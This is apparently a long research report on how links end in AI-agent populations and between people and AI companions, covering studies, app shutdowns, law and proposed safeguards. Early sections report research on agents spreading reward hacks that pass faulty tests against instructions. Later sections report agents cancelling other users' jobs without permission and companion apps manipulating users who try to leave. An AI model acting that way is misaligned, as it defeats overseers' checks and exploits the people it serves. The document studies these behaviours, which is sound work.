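The remaining 62 agents never noticed. When they finished their work, they found no problems left, so they either checked for new ones in an endless loop or quit, according to the paper's description, which the forum user skybrian quotes in *A case study on emergent cheating and whistleblowing in autonomous research swarms*.

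The rules failed first, and most of the group then stopped working because it had nothing to do. Cutting links with the cheaters would hardly have helped, because everyone could still read their method in the library. The researchers also argue that closing the channels would have been a mistake, since the objectors used the same channels to find the fraud. The Next Web reports that they don't think repairing graders is enough either, because agents can find new flaws faster than people can fix them. A better grader would still have stopped this method.

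Experiments in Vaid (2026), *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, help explain why the objectors had so little effect. The agents received programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by writing code that the instructions forbade. Among agents on GPT-5.6 Luna, 7% cheated when working alone, and 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

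A warning from an honest agent worked much better when the shared record didn't say whether the cheat had passed. In that case 20% of agents cheated after the warning, compared with 82% when the record marked the cheat as accepted. DeepMind's objectors faced the harder case, because the library contained only accepted proofs. In Vaid's experiments, announcing that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying only from 96% to 68%, so a platform should probably hide a known cheat as well as condemn it.

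Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours and couldn't change its links. One agent in each network always cheated. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Three rounds after the first cheating appeared, it had reached 30% of agents in networks where the honest agents stayed silent and 12% in those where they posted warnings. Cheating spread a little less in networks of tight groups (26%) than in random networks (34%). Theorists who favour such groups would expect this, but the experiment was too small to confirm the difference.

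When these networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. If they had been able to cut off every cheater permanently, they would have lost many partners over an offence that did not recur. Cheating can persist longer, however. In a different experiment, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record. The model also matters, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat.

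### Teams in which nobody takes charge

DeepMind's objectors knew about the problem but had no authority to deal with it. An agent may also be able to fix a problem but leave it alone because fixing it isn't part of its task. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, in which a project manager divided the work among eight programmers. All the agents in a team ran on the same Claude model, and the researchers tested five models.

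In one task, the agents wrote software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average, but they could not meet both targets. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the agents had to catch at least 27 cases. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, which brought the average to at least $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to decide how far to favour safety over cost.

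Teams caught fewer cases than single agents. The gap was largest for Mythos Preview, the most capable model, at 59 percentage points. It was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 or less for the other two. But capability doesn't consistently predict the gap. When the task was to build a news recommender without promoting misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17.

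Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished system on real data, to discover that it missed patients, or to fix the problem if they discovered it. The table gives the estimated improvement over an ordinary team and the share of that improvement statistically accounted for by these three behaviours.

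| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught (percentage points) | Share explained by testing, discovering and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 13 | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 | 76% |
| Team with a safety document | 15 | 6% |
| Team with both lead and document | 32 | 62% |

The safety lead was one of the eight programmers, responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any file. The document stated the safety requirements, and the manager wrote it before dividing up the work. It seems to have made agents more cautious without making them check more. Only the combination worked reliably across the five models. The lead alone had uneven results on two of them, and the group chat's average gain could be due to chance.

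Having agents review one another's work did not reliably close the gap, even when reviewers were asked to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably close it either. On the recommender, the evidence for diffusion of responsibility was weaker, and the combined measure only partly closed the gap for Opus 4.6. In ten consulting tasks, an independent ethics lead had a similar benefit for Opus 4.1, which showed the clearest gap in those tasks.

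No links were lost in these teams and every agent kept working, but oversight of each team as a whole failed. A similar failure could let links disappear unnoticed in a large population if each agent looked after its own partners and none had the job of watching for widespread losses. Giving a named agent that job, and the authority to act, would be a sensible precaution. That agent would need a backup. So would the manager, because the eight programmers in the basic team had links only with the manager and losing it would have isolated them all.

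### One agent each, or one for everybody

A team like this has a common goal, but people who each use their own agent to manage a shared budget or calendar may want different things. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared three arrangements in 77 scenarios: one coordinator serving all the users, a separate agent for each user that could message the others, and separate agents that could not message each other. Teams of separate agents did worse overall than the coordinator in all four settings.

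In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. These are the average values of the completed work, as a share of the best possible result:

| Model | One coordinator | Separate agents with messages | Separate agents without messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% | 2% |

Many agents in the larger teams never acted. With Sonnet 5, 66% of agents acted at least once in teams of four, but 10% did in teams of sixteen. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the share dropped from 82% to 25%. For its user, an inactive agent is much the same as a lost one. GPT and Qwen agents also stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission, about four to seven times per run. These runs usually scored higher than others in the same scenario, so a group can be more productive while its members give one another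 good reason to leave.

In a simulated clinic, 17 to 52 agents tried to book urgent patients into a full calendar, and some patients lost contact with their agents. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Terra without a message channel often returned empty replies, and after five in a row the software retired them for the rest of the run. In the scenarios where patients called several times with new details, 75 calls went to retired agents. At least 63 of 1,045 urgent patients called back and got no answer, and none of them got an appointment in time. These links ended because the software retired the agents, not because of a quarrel or betrayal. The software needed to restart each agent or pass its patients to another one.

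More communication did not always help. With Opus 5, separate agents succeeded in 81% of clinic cases without messages and in about 70% with them, probably because the agents could coordinate through shared patient notes. A set of plain instructions helped most, raising success from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%. The instructions included booking the patient before ending the call and acting on relevant information from anyone.

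In the last setting, personal assistants placed a shared food order or booking. One user had a special request, which the coordinator honoured about twice as often as a team did. The agent that completed the order had almost always been sent the request, but the message had reached it before it finished in only 47% to 67% of cases. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with a check that prevented an agent from completing an order while it had unread messages. With Opus 5, 73% of these runs honoured the request, compared with 46% of reruns without the check. Giving one lead agent sole control of the checkout made almost no difference.

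A lead was much more useful for sharing the computing budget. With instructions to put the most valuable work first, a team with a lead outperformed the single coordinator in groups of four and eight users. This matters for link loss because every user loses an agent at once if a single coordinator fails. In a team with a lead, each user has a separate agent and might lose only the coordination if the lead fails, provided that the agents don't all depend on the same model or server.

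### Who answers whom on Moltbook

The members of Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, have no common task holding them together. According to *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026), 19.7% of reply connections were reciprocated. Each mutual pair accounts for two connections, so about 11% of the pairs in contact were mutual, which is between the two estimates in the first section.

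The paper compares its figure of 19.7% with 30% to 70% on some human networks. Twitter is closer, at 22% of follower relationships being mutual, according to a figure cited by Zerhoudi and colleagues. But following someone takes no continuing effort, so it isn't closely comparable to replying. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* also finds fewer mutual pairs than chance would produce.

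Whether Moltbook is a connected network depends on whether an unanswered comment counts as a connection. If it does, over 97% of agents belong to one component. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) examined a smaller sample both ways. It found only five components when it ignored the direction of comments, but 366 when agents shared a component only if each could reach the other by following that direction. The paper's averages imply a sample of about 380 agents, so nearly every agent was in a component of its own.

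These snapshots can't show how long a contact lasted. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' longer record, the main failure was that agents stopped taking part, not that they broke off lasting links. Even if lasting links did form, the network's shape would make it fragile. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* describes it as largely hubs surrounded by agents with few connections, so many agents could be cut off if a few hubs became inactive.

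Current agents may be poorly equipped for lasting relationships. Researchers at Anthropic observe that agents cooperate efficiently when they can use one another as tools, but struggle to treat one another as distinct, long-lived peers. Memory may be part of the reason. Moltbook's agents kept no memories between sessions, whereas every agent in Emergence World received a list of its relationships and past dealings at each turn. In three of Emergence World's five towns, agents declared more than a third of all possible relationships.

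## What happens when many people lose an AI partner

AI agents may form few lasting relationships with one another, but many people have formed them with AI companions, which are chatbots designed for friendship, romance or emotional support. A single decision by the company that runs a companion app can end or alter all of its users' links, and companies have made several such decisions since 2023. These are real cases of common-cause loss, but researchers have mostly recorded how users felt and have not counted the links that ended.

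### Replika: the same app, a different partner

On February 3, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the American company behind the companion app Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. The company responded by removing erotic role-play for users in every country. Companions that used to flirt back now replied, "let's change the subject". On March 24, the company let anyone who had joined before February 1 return to the earlier version.

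Many users reacted to the Replika update as if a partner had rejected them or died. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) explains this reaction as identity discontinuity, the user's sense that the companion is no longer the one they knew. The update itself cut nobody off, so a count of links immediately before and after it would have shown no loss.

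Their first two studies measured how much users valued the relationship. In one, 101 Replika users from Reddit rated their companion above a close friend for closeness, support and satisfaction, but below a close family member. In the other, 120 users rated how much they would mourn the permanent loss of various things on a 100-point scale. Replika averaged 64, a pet 75 and a favourite brand 47. They expected to be about as disappointed to lose a favourite app as to lose Replika, but to mourn Replika more, so the mourning was more than annoyance at losing a useful product. However, the volunteers came from Replika's online communities and were probably among its most attached users. Participants in the first study felt about as close to their human colleagues as to apps and brands.

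De Freitas and colleagues collected 12,793 posts that 3,784 people wrote in Reddit's Replika communities in January and February 2023. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day before the update to 141 a day after it, and positive posts rose from 24 to 60. No similar shift occurred at the same time of year in 2022, or after another Replika update in June 2023. The total number of posts with phrases that suggest mental-health problems rose from 4 to 63, only 0.65% of the posts after the update. The total mentioning refunds rose from 3 to 321. The refund posts are the closest thing to evidence that links ended, because a user who wants a refund may be about to leave, but they don't show how many users left.

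Two experiments then tested the explanation. In the first, 320 users of companion apps imagined that an update had either changed nothing or made their companion cold, so that it rejected attempts to spend time together. Some also read that they could return to the original version. These are their average mourning scores:

| Imagined update | No option to return | Option to return |
|---|---|---|
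| Companion unchanged | 8 | 16 |
| Companion turned cold | 51 | 39 |

The option to return removed about 12 of the 42 points that coldness had added to mourning. But it raised mourning when nothing had changed, perhaps because the offer made people suspect a hidden change. A provider that offers a way back should therefore say exactly what it has altered. The Reddit posts end in February, before the real restoration in March, so they can't show whether it helped.

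The second experiment, with 302 users, tested improvements. When users imagined a companion with better language skills, average mourning was 21, compared with 14 for no change. It reached 40 when the upgrade let the companion talk to 8,000 other people at once and be in love with 600 of them. Users agreed that this version was technically more capable. An update that a company's engineers consider a plain improvement could therefore make many people feel they had lost a partner.

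### Closing a service, retiring a model

Soulmate, another companion app, shut down later in 2023. According to Futurism, some of its users had moved there from Replika after the February update, so the closure was their second upheaval within months. Banks (2024) asked 58 Soulmate users open-ended questions in the days before and after the closure. Most described the loss as a literal or metaphorical death. Most coped by capturing their companion's personality to recreate it on another platform, often involving the companion in their plans. Futurism describes a man who questioned his companion, Sam, and used the answers to build an imitation elsewhere. A woman asked her companion whether she should do the same, but the chatbot advised against it, and she held a farewell ritual.

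The Syracuse University iSchool, where Banks works, reports that a few users were only disappointed, others were deeply distraught, and many supported one another in online forums.

Many Replika users felt that their partner had gone, even though they still had the service. A backup server would not have helped them, because they wanted the old behaviour back. It might have saved the links in Soulmate, whose users lost the service itself and in many cases hoped to keep their partner.

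The retirement of GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, falls between these cases. ChatGPT is a general-purpose assistant, but some people used it as a companion. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but brought it back within 24 hours after paying customers complained, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on February 13, which gave users 15 days' notice. Only 0.1% of users were still choosing it by then, which is 100,000 people for every 100 million users.

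Only some of the complaints were about attachment. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the backlash and found signs of attachment in 27% of them, and of both attachment and practical dependence in about 6%. Some users had built their work around the model, and others objected to losing the choice of model. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a similar mix of comments in Japanese and English. One user had cried all morning, while another thought the new version reasoned badly.

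Users often called GPT-4o's successors cold or soulless. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested this complaint and did not find that the newer models had lost their empathy. If that is right, people can feel that they have lost a partner even when the trait they miss is still there. A provider that matches the old model on a few measured traits might then still not prevent this reaction.

The case with the most AI partners at stake was probably in China in July 2026. New national rules on chatbots that offer continuing emotional interaction took effect on July 15. The same day, ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, the country's two largest chatbot apps, closed the feature that let users create their own characters. Some users had modelled their characters on dead relatives. The companies had given about ten days' notice, according to Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules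 Draw a New Line*.

Doubao had over 8 million such characters and 26 million monthly users in May 2024. Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* reports that it had 382 million users by June 2026, but no newer count of characters exists. Many of the characters were probably idle, so it is unclear how many standing links ended.

Qwen shut its feature down immediately, while Doubao gave users three months to move their characters to a sister app, Maoxiang, before deleting them on October 15. The people Sixth Tone interviewed found the replacements disappointing. Li, a 24-year-old student, had spent more than five hours a day talking to a video-game character. She tried to rebuild him on other platforms, but the copies were never as good. Tang, who used her characters to develop stories, gave up on Maoxiang because it had advertisements and its AI broke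 character too easily.

### Whether users give up on AI altogether

In the companion cases, people who lost one AI mostly moved to another instead of withdrawing from AIs in general. Replika users moved to Soulmate, Soulmate users moved to apps such as Paradot and Chai, and some Doubao users paid for new characters elsewhere. A failure by one AI could still lower people's trust in all the others, and a loss at one company could then lead people to withdraw more widely.

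This is weak evidence, because people who had given up on AI would have had little reason to stay in the forums where researchers and journalists found the others. People can also move to another app without trusting it much. Doubao's users suspected that Maoxiang would not reproduce the characters they knew, but many had no better option. When a company closes a service, its users have a reason to distrust companies, but they may not start to doubt what other chatbots tell them. An AI that gave dangerous advice might reduce trust in AI much more widely.

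To measure any spillover, researchers would have to record people's trust in several AI systems before and after one of them failed. None of the studies of these closures did so. In an experiment by Tan, Li and Wu, people were more willing to reinvest with an AI than with a person after a loss. But that experiment concerned trust in the same partner, so it doesn't show whether trust in other AI systems changes.

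Migration is also risky, because if most users who leave one app choose the same replacement, a failure of the replacement will break all their links at once.

### When losing the link may help

A harmful relationship can be as painful to lose as a good one, so users' grief doesn't show that a provider should have preserved the link. Chen, another of Sixth Tone's interviewees, had modelled a Doubao character on her ex-boyfriend and exchanged over 35,000 messages with it. She became addicted to the conversations, which made her cling to the past. When Doubao closed the feature, she was overcome with grief and paid to recreate the character on another platform.

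A user's decision to stay isn't proof of benefit either. Harvard Gazette's *'I exist solely for you, remember?'* (2025) describes a working paper by De Freitas and co-authors on how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. Many responded with emotional manipulation, and some users then talked up to 14 times as much after their goodbye. People can also feel trapped without such tactics. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) point out in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* that a relationship with an AI has no natural end, so the user has to end it, and that some Replika users report guilt about "abandoning" a companion by deleting it.

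Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, tried to separate ordinary attachment from harmful dependence. They define overreliance as emotional reliance that becomes more intense or compulsive, shuts out other people, or weakens the user's own judgement. After removing conversations that were only fictional role-play, they examined 114 that 110 adults had donated from Character.AI and Replika. They found behaviour related to overreliance in 63.2% of the conversations, but in only 9.8% of users' messages. They found evidence of harm to the user or the user's relationships in 12 conversations (10.5%).

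So most conversations with warning signs contained no visible harm. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that providers should respond to recurring patterns and escalate gradually. They could have missed harm that happened outside the chat, and people who donate their conversations may differ from those who don't. Still, the results count against cutting off every attached user on the same day.

De Freitas and colleagues also cite evidence that AI companions benefit users. An earlier study of their own found that companions reduce loneliness, and in other studies Replika users reported greater well-being and fewer suicidal thoughts. The studies based on users' own reports are less convincing, because satisfied users are more likely to keep using an app and answer questions about it. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026), a review by researchers at Google, found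 that companionship can relieve loneliness at once, but that prolonged use may lead to dependence and make the demands of human relationships harder to tolerate.

The benefits may also depend on who the user is. Denton and colleagues cite long-term gains for people who already have a moderate social network, while Just Security mentions research in which brief exchanges especially helped the most isolated older adults. These findings could both be true, because a short conversation may relieve someone's loneliness even if years of conversation don't do them good. But they make it hard for a provider to decide in advance which links to protect.

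Providers sometimes end links to protect people. Character.AI banned users under 18 from open-ended chat after a 14-year-old who had used one of its chatbots intensively for months died by suicide. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) calls the ban a much-needed intervention, although several users described it as "absolute hell". The paper argues that such endings are often necessary, and that the damage comes from ending a relationship without helping the person who loses it.

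A guarantee of permanent access could also protect a faulty model. Knox and colleagues note that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. Users may become attached to a model partly because of such faults and then oppose its removal. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* reports a researcher's warning that such attachment is itself a safety problem. A sensible commitment would promise users notice and help with the transition, but let the provider withdraw a dangerous model quickly.

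### Notice, export and a way back

Providers have used several safeguards in these cases. Researchers have tested only one of them in an experiment, the option to return to an earlier version, and the losses in that experiment were imaginary. The evidence for the others comes from what users said afterwards.

Notice of a closure gives people time to save conversations and say goodbye. Soulmate's users used the time to record their companions' personalities, and Li spent her last day with her character going over shared memories. Nobody has compared notice periods, so neither OpenAI's 15 days nor the ten days in China is based on research into how long people need. Notice may also prolong the distress of someone who spends the time looking for a way to prevent the closure.

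A gradual transition keeps the old version available beside the new one. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes this option for organisations, which can turn on selected older models for a limited period while they adapt their work. GPT-4o's return in August 2025 gave individual users something similar by accident. About six months later, only 0.1% of users were choosing it, which suggests that most people had been able to move on. But OpenAI had restored it for paying customers, so if the 0.1% refers to all users, the share among those who could still choose GPT-4o was higher.

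Export lets users take their data elsewhere. In *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents*, Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues (2025) recommend making data portable, telling users how long a system will last, and accepting a duty of care towards people who invest emotionally or financially in it. An export normally contains only the record of past conversations and perhaps the companion's written character, but the companion's behaviour also depends on the underlying model. The same material can therefore produce a noticeably different partner on another model, which may be why Li's copies disappointed her.

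Some people can avoid this problem by using the same model another way. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* states that the models retired from ChatGPT remain available through the company's API, which lets other software use them. A user with some technical skill could connect GPT-4o to another chat program and give it their old companion's character and history. Most people who relied on ChatGPT probably could not do this without help.

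A provider can also preserve a retired model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its behaviour. OpenAI could bring GPT-4o back in a day only because it still had them. Storing the weights makes a later return possible, but it doesn't maintain users' links to the model while nobody can use it. Knox and colleagues propose insurance to pay for the servers needed to keep a companion running, or contracts that oblige a company to release its code when it ends a product. These proposals might have helped Soulmate's users, whose provider disappeared, but no companion company in these cases had adopted them.

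A way back may not always be good for users. Poonsiriwong and colleagues studied posts about the end of AI relationships from five Reddit communities about AI companions. People who thought a change could be reversed often got stuck in repeated attempts to fix their companion, while those who ended the relationship themselves showed more closure. This seems to conflict with the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, in which the option to return reduced mourning. The results may differ because the experiment offered a definite return, whereas many Reddit users only hoped for one. If so, a provider should either restore the old version promptly or make clear that it won't come back.

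Poonsiriwong and colleagues propose designing the end of the relationship before it begins. One of their prototypes is a cloud-shaped companion with a built-in lifespan that the user knows about from the start. Other prototypes help users practise social skills and set goals for relationships with people, so that the end of the companion is a step towards human company. Knox and colleagues mention a precedent in the Tamagotchi, a virtual pet of the 1990s. Some well-kept Tamagotchis found a mate and moved away instead of dying. These ideas are plausible, but the prototypes are illustrations, and no one has yet tested them on users facing a real loss. Companies that sell subscriptions also have little reason to build in an end date.

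### What the law requires

China's new rules are unusual in covering the end of a companion service. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that a provider must tell users before it ends the service, or publish a notice promptly if advance warning isn't possible. It must also let users copy and delete their chat history. The full text of the rules, which the law firm City-Yuwa (2026) has translated into Japanese, sets no minimum notice period and doesn't require a provider to transfer characters, offer a gradual transition or keep an old model running. So a company could comply with the notice rule by warning users a few days before it deleted everything.

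Most of the rules concern dependence. Providers may not cater to users so excessively that they induce emotional dependence and damage real relationships. They may not offer virtual partners or relatives to minors, and they must remind every user to watch the time after two hours of continuous use. Ordinary work and study assistants are exempt unless they involve continuing emotional interaction. Just Security notes that this boundary is unclear, since a writing assistant can become a confidant. The large platforms closed their custom characters and kept their general assistants, while some smaller companion apps continued to operate. Users who moved to those apps may have less protection than before.

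American state laws deal mainly with how a companion behaves while the service is running. According to Just Security, California and New York require companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI and to have procedures for users at risk of suicide. Laws in Oregon and Washington, which take effect on January 1, 2027, also restrict manipulative tactics aimed at minors, such as messages that simulate abandonment. Just Security's summary lists no duty to notify users or offer an export when a service closes.

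In both Italy and China, companies made the sudden changes in response to rules meant to protect users. Regulators could reduce the risk of such sudden changes by setting separate deadlines for new and existing relationships. For example, a company might have to stop offering a prohibited kind of companion immediately, but have several months to wind down adults' existing relationships, or less time if a user was in danger.

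## Institutional safeguards proposed for populations of agents

In a population of AI agents, thousands of links could end because of a claim that nobody had checked, whereas users of a companion app that closes can at least find out who ended their links. Suppose an agent translates contracts for 5,000 client agents, and one client reports that the translator has leaked a confidential document. The report is false, but it spreads, and within an hour 4,000 clients have dropped the translator. Some of them then notice that it runs on a language model, M, that also powers 300 other agents, decide that M must be unsafe, and drop those agents too.

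Insecure infrastructure is hard to replace once everyone depends on it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the protocol that internet networks use to tell one another which addresses they can reach. Networks accept these announcements without proof. In 2008, a Pakistani internet provider that was trying to block YouTube at home accidentally announced a false route, and YouTube went down worldwide. A version of the protocol with verifiable announcements exists, but networks have been slow to adopt it.

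Chan and colleagues argue that agents need outside systems as well as training to behave well. These systems would trace actions to whoever took them, shape how agents deal with one another, and detect and reverse harm. Hammond and colleagues recommend several of the same systems, along with more varied models and more gradual updates. In the table, "deployed" means that the safeguard is in ordinary use, "tested" that researchers have tried it with AI agents or in simulations, and "proposed" that it is still an idea.

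| Stage of the case | Safeguard | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Before the report | Persistent identity for agents | Deployed in places, with no common standard |
| | A responsible person or company behind each agent | Deployed for many online accounts, proposed for dealings between agents |
| | Certification of agents | Proposed |
| The report arrives | Shared record of incidents that agents can report to | Proposed |
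| | Checks on reports, with penalties for false ones | Tested |
| Clients leave | Graduated sanctions | Tested in part |
| | Brake on mass removal | Proposed (stock exchanges have a similar device) |
| Suspicion reaches the model | Variety of models and fallback partners | Proposed for whole populations |
| Repair | Appeals | Tested, with poor results |
| | Reversal of mistaken actions | Deployed for bank payments, proposed for links |
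| Any stage | Human power to stop an agent | Deployed in some agent software |

### Knowing which agent did what

The accusation could concern model M, the translation software built on it, or the one running copy that handled the document. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that internet engineers have not always clearly distinguished a piece of software from a particular running copy of it. If clients can identify only the software, they have to suspect every copy, and if they can identify only the model, they have to suspect 300 other agents as well. Chan and colleagues propose an ID for each running copy, which could keep the blame on one copy and also connect sub-agents to the agent that created them.

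A lasting identity also gives the translator a record to defend itself with. It keeps a real offender from returning under a new name, which *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* says can happen in any reputation system without persistent identities. Chan and colleagues also propose linking agents to a legally responsible person or company, whose name a trusted intermediary could keep confidential. If an attacker supported the false report with 500 fake agents, the intermediary could reveal that they all had one owner, and clients could count them as a single witness.

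The OpenID Foundation (2026) warns that agents often log in with a person's credentials, so their actions look the same as that person's in every log. If the client in the example works this way, an investigator may not be able to tell whether the client or its owner leaked the document.

The best kind of identity for security may not be the best for preserving social links. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) proposes short-lived identities tied to a signature of the agent's current code and model, so that operators can quickly isolate an altered agent. But if a translator agent's record restarted with each new identity, the agent would keep losing its reputation. It would need a lasting name as well as short-lived credentials.

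An ID that reveals the model also makes the second wave of losses easier to cause, because a client can shut out all 300 agents with one rule. *Risks and Controls* describes a partial remedy, in which an agent proves a claim without disclosing the details behind it. The translator could prove that its model had passed a safety test without naming the model. If M had a dangerous fault, though, clients would need to know which agents ran on it. Investigators should therefore have access to the model's name even when clients don't.

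Standards bodies are still working on agent identity. In February, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher et al., 2026), which asked whether an agent's identity should be fixed or temporary and how to revoke it. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper drew over 600 formal responses. In August, NIST's *Back to the Future* explained that companies can already identify their own agents with standards such as OAuth 2.0 and SPIFFE, but have little control over the identity of a customer's agent. The FIDO standards body was still in the early phases of its work on linking an agent's credentials to its user. NIST published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) in October, but its demonstration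 project has not yet delivered its main guidance.

Agent identity was also a recurring theme at the latest meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards. Flanagan left the meeting worried about privacy, because an identifier that follows an agent from service to service could reveal its owner's illness or job search. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) quotes Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, as saying that the US government has no unified system across agencies for establishing an AI agent's identity.

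Knowing the translator's identity doesn't tell clients whether it handles documents safely, so Chan and colleagues propose certificates. For example, an auditor might confirm that the translator deletes every document after use, which would give clients a reason to doubt the accusation. But certificates can mislead. The company TRUSTe certified websites' privacy policies, often without any checking, and Chan and colleagues cite evidence that the sites it certified were significantly less trustworthy than others.

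### Checking the report before acting on it

If each of the 4,000 departing clients posts its own warning, the public record will hold 4,001 warnings about one alleged leak. A shared incident record could instead hold a single entry, marked as unverified until someone investigates it. Chan and colleagues want agents to be able to file such reports, with filters to block large numbers of spurious ones. The incident databases they describe were designed for reports from people, and no mechanism commits governments or companies to respond.

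The Technology Policy Institute (2026) summarises comments that organisations sent to NIST. Lockheed Martin and the AI Policy Network asked for a public database of AI vulnerabilities, like the one for ordinary software flaws. Anthropic and Microsoft argued that current US definitions of a security incident don't fit cases where an authorised agent causes harm. Under a definition that covers only break-ins, the alleged leak might not count as an incident.

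Agents can already rate one another in registries, but these would not have protected the translator. A proposed standard, ERC-8004, lets agents register an identity and leave feedback about others, and its registries have run on the Ethereum blockchain since January 2026. *AgentValve* (2026) cites measurements by Xiong and colleagues, who found that the feedback rarely comes with evidence that the two agents dealt with each other, and that anyone can manipulate the scores very cheaply. Requiring proof of a transaction would help, but it would not have stopped the report about the translator, which came from a real client.

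*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) goes further and makes false reports costly. A report from an agent with an ordinary reputation is enough to trigger a check but not a penalty. If the check fails to confirm the report, the reporter loses reputation, and its later reports count for less. With equal gains and losses, an agent could mix true and false reports and keep a usable reputation indefinitely, so each false report costs more than the one before:

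reputation = (α + *v*) / (α + β + *v* + *k*(1 + 2 + … + *f*)).

Here *v* is the number of valid reports, *f* is the number of false ones, and *k* is the severity of the penalty. α and β set a newcomer's reputation. With α = β = 1 and *k* = 3, a newcomer starts at 0.5, and an agent that has filed ten valid and ten false reports drops to 0.06.

The same formula penalizes honest agents that file many reports. An agent that is wrong 1% of the time has a reputation of 0.86 after 1,000 reports, 0.40 after 10,000 and 0.06 after 100,000, as low as that of the agent that filed ten false reports out of twenty. People would rarely file thousands of reports, but a busy agent might. Letting old mistakes expire would solve this, much as offenders are readmitted after temporary ostracism.

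Checking takes time, and clients may leave in the meantime because others are leaving. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a design for knowledge bases that agents maintain together, deals with a similar problem by hiding agents' votes from one another so that each judges independently. Hiding departures for an hour or two might slow the translator's loss of clients, but if the leak were real, it would also deprive clients of a warning.

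### Ostrom's rules for penalties and disputes

Even a confirmed leak would not justify 4,000 immediate departures if it was a first, minor mistake. In *Governing the Commons*, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom described eight principles shared by communities around the world that managed common resources successfully. *Addressing Negative Commons Governance with Positive Commons Principles* (2026) restates them. The fifth is graduated sanctions, which match the penalty to the seriousness of the offence. The sixth is an accessible way to settle disputes, which *From Firms to Computation* (2025) describes as rapid and low-cost.

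*Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources* (2026) models graduated sanctions as penalties that rise with the number of past violations. They are close to the opposite of grim trigger, the rule under which one defection ends cooperation for good, and the paper argues that they handle mistakes and unreliable information better. The early penalties are mild warnings that give an agent a chance to correct itself before anyone ends a link. *Deliberative Curation* sets out a scale for agents that runs from a warning through limits on activity and suspension to a ban. Under that scheme, the translator would have received at most a warning, and its other clients would have had no reason to leave.

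A warning may have no effect on an agent that keeps no memory between sessions. *Deliberative Curation* argues that sanctions can still contain the damage, since an agent limited to handling ten documents an hour can leak no more than that. The communities Ostrom studied also had clear boundaries, whereas a banned agent without a lasting identity can rejoin.

Researchers have tested parts of this with AI agents, and the results are mixed:

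- *Deliberative Curation* specifies its scale of sanctions but does not test it.
- In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), agents could pay to fine one another after each round of a public goods game. This did not increase cooperation for any size of model. The fines were not graduated, so the result is evidence against letting agents fine their peers at will and not against Ostrom's principle.
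- In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents that shared a simulated fishery could write laws, vote on them and live under the results. They wrote laws that would have saved the group, including some that removed members, and then voted them down.
- *Institutional AI* (2026) applies escalating penalties to language models in simulated markets. Warnings and suspensions expire, and an agent that has paid a fine can return to good standing.

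*Guardrails Between Agents* reviews an earlier experiment with a marketplace of 18 agents, the closest test of cheap dispute resolution. A mediator that guaranteed both sides of each trade did better than costly sanctions or a court that checked complaints against a public ledger. The researchers concluded that preventing defection works better than punishing it. For the translator, prevention might mean working inside a sealed system that no document can leave, so that clients could dismiss the accusation without a hearing.

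### Clearing the translator's name

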